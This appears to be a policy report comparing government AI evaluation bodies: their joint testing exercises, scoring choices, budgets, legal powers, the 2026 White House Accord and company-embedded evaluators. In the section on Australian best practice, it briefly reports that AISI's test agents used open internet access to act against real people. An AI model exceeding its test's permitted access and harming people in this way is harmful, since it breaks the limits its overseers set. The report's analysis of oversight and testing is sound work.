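In the part that Britain led, institutes ran two open-source models on hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time. The AI Office was one of three members that ran these tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It therefore has some practical experience of testing, although it had announced no evaluation under the AI Act by early December 2026.

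Most settings mattered less than the institutes had expected. Using new prompts or removing individual tools had no significant effect, and more randomness in the outputs worsened the results of only one of the two models. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped, because both models stopped improving before they had used one million. AISI later found that newer models benefit from larger token limits, so the network can't assume that its findings about a setting will hold for the next generation of models.

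The way evaluators count attempts can matter far more. Each model had ten attempts at each of the 79 tasks in a set called Intercode. Seah and colleagues found that one model solved 45 of these tasks on some attempts but not on others. It must have solved the remaining 34 either every time or never. If it solved s of them every time, its score depends on the rule:

- at least one success in ten attempts: (45 + s) / 79
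- success in all ten attempts: s / 79

The two scores differ by 45/79, or 57 percentage points, whatever s is. If s is 20, the model scores 82% under the first rule and 25% under the second. If it solved the 45 unreliable tasks half the time, its average over all attempts would be 54%. The first score is most useful for judging the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, and the second for judging whether a company can rely on the model. If the British institute used the first rule and the Japanese institute used the second, they could report 82% and 25% for equally capable models.

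Mistakes in a test can lower the score too. The instructions for one Intercode task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

### What the members agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of consensus that the network published in February 2026. The network agreed, for example, that evaluators should set a clear objective beforehand, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, estimate the uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures.

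The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed guidance in July. Its *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to score all models' answers by the same criteria, but lets them vary the prompts if they want to find the most each model can do. It also tells them to run each question several times, compare automatic graders' scores with people's on a representative sample, and record the model's version, host and settings.

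Like AISI, evaluators should tune their prompts on questions that don't count toward the final score. As a starting point, the guidance suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for that score. For a set the size of Intercode, that would leave about 20 tasks, and a score of 50% on 20 tasks has a margin of error of plus or minus 22 percentage points. The guidance notes that the number of questions matters more than the percentage. A small set may not have enough questions for both tuning and scoring.

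The agreement covers only automated tests that use existing question sets. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of models' tendencies and human uplift studies. These come closest to real misuse or loss of control. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) recommends disabling internet access where a test doesn't need it, to prevent cheating. It came out on 24 July, four days before AISI discovered that its agents had used open internet access to act against real people.

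Members haven't settled how much evaluators should disclose or how flexible a common report template should be. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible, but would withhold, for example, test data on biological weapons and details of jailbreaks. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* presents its proposals as principles for making results easier to compare, but the other members haven't adopted them.

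### Mutual recognition and unreleased models

Mutual recognition would mean that one institute accepts another's result instead of repeating the test. The network has announced no such agreement, and its guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results. Members also use results for different purposes. The UK's AISI advises ministers, while the EU AI Office may have to defend a finding in court against the company concerned, so it would need much more than a summary from AISI.

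A narrower agreement, in which AI institutes accept each other's measurements but draw their own conclusions about the risk, looks more feasible. Medicines regulators in the EU and the US have a similar arrangement. They accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but each decides for itself which drugs to approve. The AI institutes would have to share the settings and full records of each test, which is hardest for the most dangerous subjects. To check a test of a model's biological skills, for example, a second institute would need the details that evaluators have most reason to keep secret.

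The network hasn't announced any arrangement for sharing unreleased models. All the models it has named in its exercises were open-weight, so members didn't need a developer's permission to test them. Developers negotiate early access with each institute separately. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together in 2024, both institutes already had agreements with the companies.

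The third exercise suggests a way round this. Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks about fraud, and Singapore ran them on its own platform. An institute with early access could likewise run the others' tests on an unreleased model and send back the scores. The model would never leave the institute, though the developer would probably still want a say in who received the results.

Adan and colleagues see a problem in this division of labour, because an institute that only supplies tasks can't choose the model, repeat the test or continue it later. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead part of the work. That is reasonable for open-weight models, but for unreleased American ones the developer and, in practice, the US government would have to agree. Having someone else run the tests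 may therefore be the best that smaller members can get.

### The American role in 2026

The US helped found the network and lead the pilot, but it took no part in the third exercise, which the network published a month after the American institute became CAISI. The US stayed in the network, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, but the stated American aims have changed. The network's founding mission statement included helping governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI's participation is meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also promised that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests".

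American methods remain influential. The July guidance builds on a NIST draft, and even the third exercise used CAISI's version of one of the hacking benchmarks. The US can therefore shape how other countries test AI models without joining their tests or giving them access to those of American companies.

In 2026 the network met at the AI summit in India in February and again in Seoul in the summer, but it mostly produced guidance. By October it had published no joint exercise since July 2025, according to Adan and colleagues. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) continued on their own, examining how agents expose private data during ordinary use, a problem they had noticed in the third exercise. It is unclear whether the American position contributed to the lack of new exercises, but the absence of the US alone doesn't explain it, since the other nine members ran the third one without the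 US.

Britain coordinates the network and has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, but neither gives it a right to access American models. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI while Britain was coordinator.

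## Legal powers, budgets and staff compared

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Budget documents support this ratio, but neither figure covers all of that government's spending on testing. The four bodies also differ in their legal powers, as the table shows. "Not published" means there is no known official figure for the body alone.

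| | UK AISI | US centre | EU AI Office | Japan AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision, no statute | Government decision, no statute | Commission decision (2024) and the AI Act | Joint decision by ministries, no statute of its own |
| Power to demand access | None | None | Yes, since August 2026 | None |
| Power to delay or stop a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but does not approve releases | None |
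| Duty to publish test results | None | None | None, but the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk | None |
| Annual budget | £60 million for research and development (2026–27) | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | Not published | Not published |
| Technical staff | Over 100 (2025–26) | Not published | Not published; about 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety (June 2026) | Not published; about 20 full-time and ten part-time staff of all kinds (2026) |
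| Reports to | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | NIST, and reportedly the White House | European Commission | Cabinet Office and the ministries involved |

AISI began as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it in 2025. Because no statute governs it, ministers can move or close it without asking Parliament. In July 2026, the government announced that AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. The US centre has the same weakness, so its supporters want Congress to write it into law. The EU AI Office is better protected because taking away its powers would require amending the AI Act.

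### What the budget figures count

DSIT's budget memorandum for 2026–27 gives AISI £60 million (DSIT, 2026). That is about $80 million, or eight times the American figure, at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' October article *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million.

The £60 million covers only research and development, and DSIT presents it as background information rather than a firm commitment. The department budgets separately for administration (£410.7 million in total) and for the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing power. It is unclear from the memorandum how much of either supports AISI. If AISI's support staff are paid from the administration budget, or its researchers use public supercomputers for free, the institute costs more than £60 million.

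Until the autumn, AISI's budget was shrinking. The £60 million was £9 million (13%) less than in 2025–26. This was the largest percentage cut of any item in DSIT's research table, although the department's total research spending rose by 3.5%. DSIT planned to keep AISI at £60 million a year until 2029–30.

The Chancellor then announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't specify the period the money covers. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would bring AISI's budget to £100 million a year, about 13 times the American centre's current $10 million. At the end of November, WSOC-TV still put the American centre's budget at one-eighth of AISI's, which is right for an AISI budget of £60 million but may soon be out of date.

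The same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit's work is close to AISI's, so British spending on testing and related work will be split across more budget lines.

The American figure is a maximum for one source of funding. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the explanatory statement for the 2026 spending law, which sets aside "up to" $10 million to expand NIST's AI work through the centre. NIST could spend less than that or support the centre from other funds. The same statement provides at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement. Even if the centre had received that $55 million as well as the $10 million, it would still have had less than AISI.

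However, this comparison covers only the US centre. The NSA doesn't publish what it spends on the classified benchmark for the pre-release review, so nobody outside the government knows how much the US spends on testing altogether, though it may well be more than Britain spends.

The centre's parent agency, NIST, also faces cuts. In May 2026 a House committee considered a bill that would give NIST around $1 billion in 2027, $160 million less than in 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2026). These numbers seem to refer to NIST's research account, which received $1.2 billion in 2026. NIST could protect the centre from such a cut only by taking more from its other research.

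### What the money buys

Running a test costs little compared with these budgets. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on AISI's hardest cyber range cost about $2,000, at the median price of $168 per run. Building the range took five months and required help from an outside security company. Most of the cost of a good test is therefore the time of the people who design it, check that it works and read the results.

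Computing could still become a serious expense for a small institute. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An institute comparing ten models on ten ranges would need 42 attempts per model on each range to tell a 30% success rate reliably from a 60% one. At $168 per attempt, the 4,200 attempts would cost about $706,000, which is less than 1% of AISI's budget but 7% of the American centre's.

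The centre's budget would also pay for only a few specialists. If each cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million would cover 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. AISI had more than 100 technical staff by the time of the department's annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector.

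Even when a law can force a company to open its model to inspectors, the government still has to recruit inspectors on public salaries. The EU AI Office has had to hire contractors to build tests, and some staff at Japan's institute split their time between it and other jobs.

Tests also become outdated so quickly that institutes have to keep paying for new ones. Even AISI's hardest range was out of date by the end of 2026. Under the budget planned before the October increase, AISI would have had to keep replacing its tests until 2030 with funding that didn't rise with inflation.

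### Access and openness

All four bodies depend on the companies' cooperation, even the EU's, which can compel them. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished 17 months* (2026). The Commission gained the power to demand access in August but continued to rely on negotiation.

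Public bodies may also come to depend on companies for computing. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government puts in £100 million. The lab is separate from AISI and will use AI to detect biological threats, so the credits do not directly compromise the testing of either company's models. But similar support for AISI from the companies it evaluates would be much harder to defend.

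The bodies differ most in what they tell the public. The UK's AISI publishes many of its results, while the American centre has largely stopped publishing. The EU AI Office hasn't announced any test results under its new powers, and Japan's institute mainly publishes guidance.

None of the four institutes has a legal duty to publish test results, so AISI's openness depends on the government, as the American centre's did. AISI has now moved closer to the prime minister, and the American centre is reportedly moving closer to the president. So far AISI's move doesn't seem to have made it more secretive, since it published the Zero Energy results in December. But a future government could tell it to stop publishing without changing any law. A duty to publish at least a summary of each evaluation, with exceptions for dangerous details, would make that harder without turning AISI into a regulator.

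### The White House Accord

Companies are meanwhile promising to hire testers of their own. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should set up four layers of checks:

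- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the other layers.

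The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the government doesn't appoint the auditor and that the accord doesn't specify a common way of testing. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards. Until they agree on them, two companies could both report a successful audit after very different checks.

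An audit of controls also differs from an evaluation of a model. Suppose a model can take over a company network. An auditor might find that the developer's filters block nearly all requests for such an attack, and conclude that the controls work. That wouldn't show how capable the model is or what would happen if someone stole it and removed the filters. The accord allows companies to hire an evaluator to test these things but doesn't require it.

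On 3 December administration officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA. Each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. The auditors should therefore be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check are due.

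It is unclear who will notice if a company misses a deadline. In early November the administration had not yet explained how it would monitor the accord, according to the Associated Press. It has set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton, to coordinate policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) states that the Force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Counting from the Force's announcement on 4 October, the report would be due around the start of February, just in time to cover how well the companies met their first deadlines.

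The accord and the American centre's testing agreements cover different sets of companies. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but aren't among the five companies with an announced testing agreement. Microsoft has a testing agreement, but its chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Replacing government testing with the accord would leave out at least Microsoft and the Chinese companies that make the strongest open-weight models.

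### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than an annual audit. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, who are testers from outside organisations working inside the company. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, the Indian news agency ANI reported.

The main objection is that a company can limit what a private evaluator sees or end the arrangement, as the Associated Press points out. An evaluator that expects to be hired again has a reason to phrase a bad result gently. If the company dismisses the evaluator anyway, the evaluator may lose its income and its access to the evidence, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from telling anyone why it was dismissed.

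Companies can refuse government testers as well as private ones, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. But AISI doesn't lose its budget when that happens, and it has ways to respond that a private testing firm lacks. Its director could tell a parliamentary committee about the refusal, and ministers could raise it with the company and the US government.

The best argument for private evaluators is that they can draw on more people and get closer access to the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite an estimate that AI assurance, the checking of AI systems, has created 12,500 jobs in Britain, while AISI has about 100 technical staff. Only a small share of those 12,500 people could test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, but private firms can pay more than the government and grow faster.

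Closer access is probably the greater advantage. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and months of internal use, when AISI thinks many risks now emerge, whereas the American government's review lasts at most 30 days. Embedded evaluators can also learn from developers about failed experiments and near misses that would never appear in test results. If the companies keep their promise, these evaluators may well know more about a new model than any government does.

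But knowing about a danger is useful only if the evaluator is free to report it. Companies could make the arrangement more credible by giving evaluators fixed-term contracts that the company can't end early over an unwelcome finding, and by letting them report directly to the government. Companies could also agree to announce publicly whenever they dismiss an evaluator or restrict its access. The government wouldn't need to hire many more testers for any of this.

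### What is left for the state

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that independent checks become weaker when companies police their own models and the government's role is unclear. The expert surveys did not settle whether auditors should be public or private. Governments may be able to use both, because some of the work suits a public body better.

Governments can draw on classified knowledge about weapons, and they can give rival companies' models the same test. A company's own evaluator usually sees only that company's unreleased models, so it can't tell whether a worrying result is unusual.

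A public tester could also check the private ones. Suppose evaluators report 50 test results in a year and five are badly wrong. If AISI repeated ten of the 50 tests, chosen at random, and each repeat reliably exposed any mistake, it would have a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. That would take far fewer staff than repeating everything, and evaluators would have a reason to be careful because they wouldn't know which results AISI would check. But AISI would need access to the same version of the model, so the problem of consent would remain.

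Under a less demanding proposal from Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI would help set requirements for evaluation firms, especially those that check AI for critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that meet them. Certification would help buyers recognise a competent evaluator but wouldn't protect that evaluator from being dismissed.

Car safety is a precedent for public testing alongside an industry's own. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to the Associated Press. Anyone can buy a car once it is on sale, but only the developer has an unreleased AI model, so a government needs either an agreement or a law to test it.

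### What others want governments to spend

OpenAI has called for more money for the American centre but hasn't publicly said how much. The most specific American proposal is the $100 million a year in the draft of the Great American AI Act, which is more than AISI's £60 million. The act would only authorise the money, so Congress would still have to include it in its annual spending bills.

In a survey, O'Brien and colleagues asked what an extra $10 million over two years would achieve in a single research area. The centre has at most $10 million a year for all its work. An extra $90 million a year could pay for a programme of the size in the survey in 18 areas at once, if the centre could find enough qualified people, which seems doubtful in the short term.

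Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that people in the industry have called for a large investment in ways to verify what AI developers are doing. They suggest that Britain's AISI develop a research programme on this or a similar subject with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research and has a budget of £220 million for 2026–27. They also warn against turning AISI into a research funder, which could overstretch its technical staff.

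Governments don't have to fund all of this from general taxation. DSIT expected to receive about £231 million in 2026–27 through the communications regulator Ofcom, and about £121 million in fees through the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Britain could similarly charge the developers of frontier models a fee to pay for independent testing. If the fee were compulsory, a company couldn't withdraw its money after a bad result, as it could with a private audit contract. The fee would require legislation, and Parliament would have to set it so that AISI's budget didn't depend on the success of the companies it tests.
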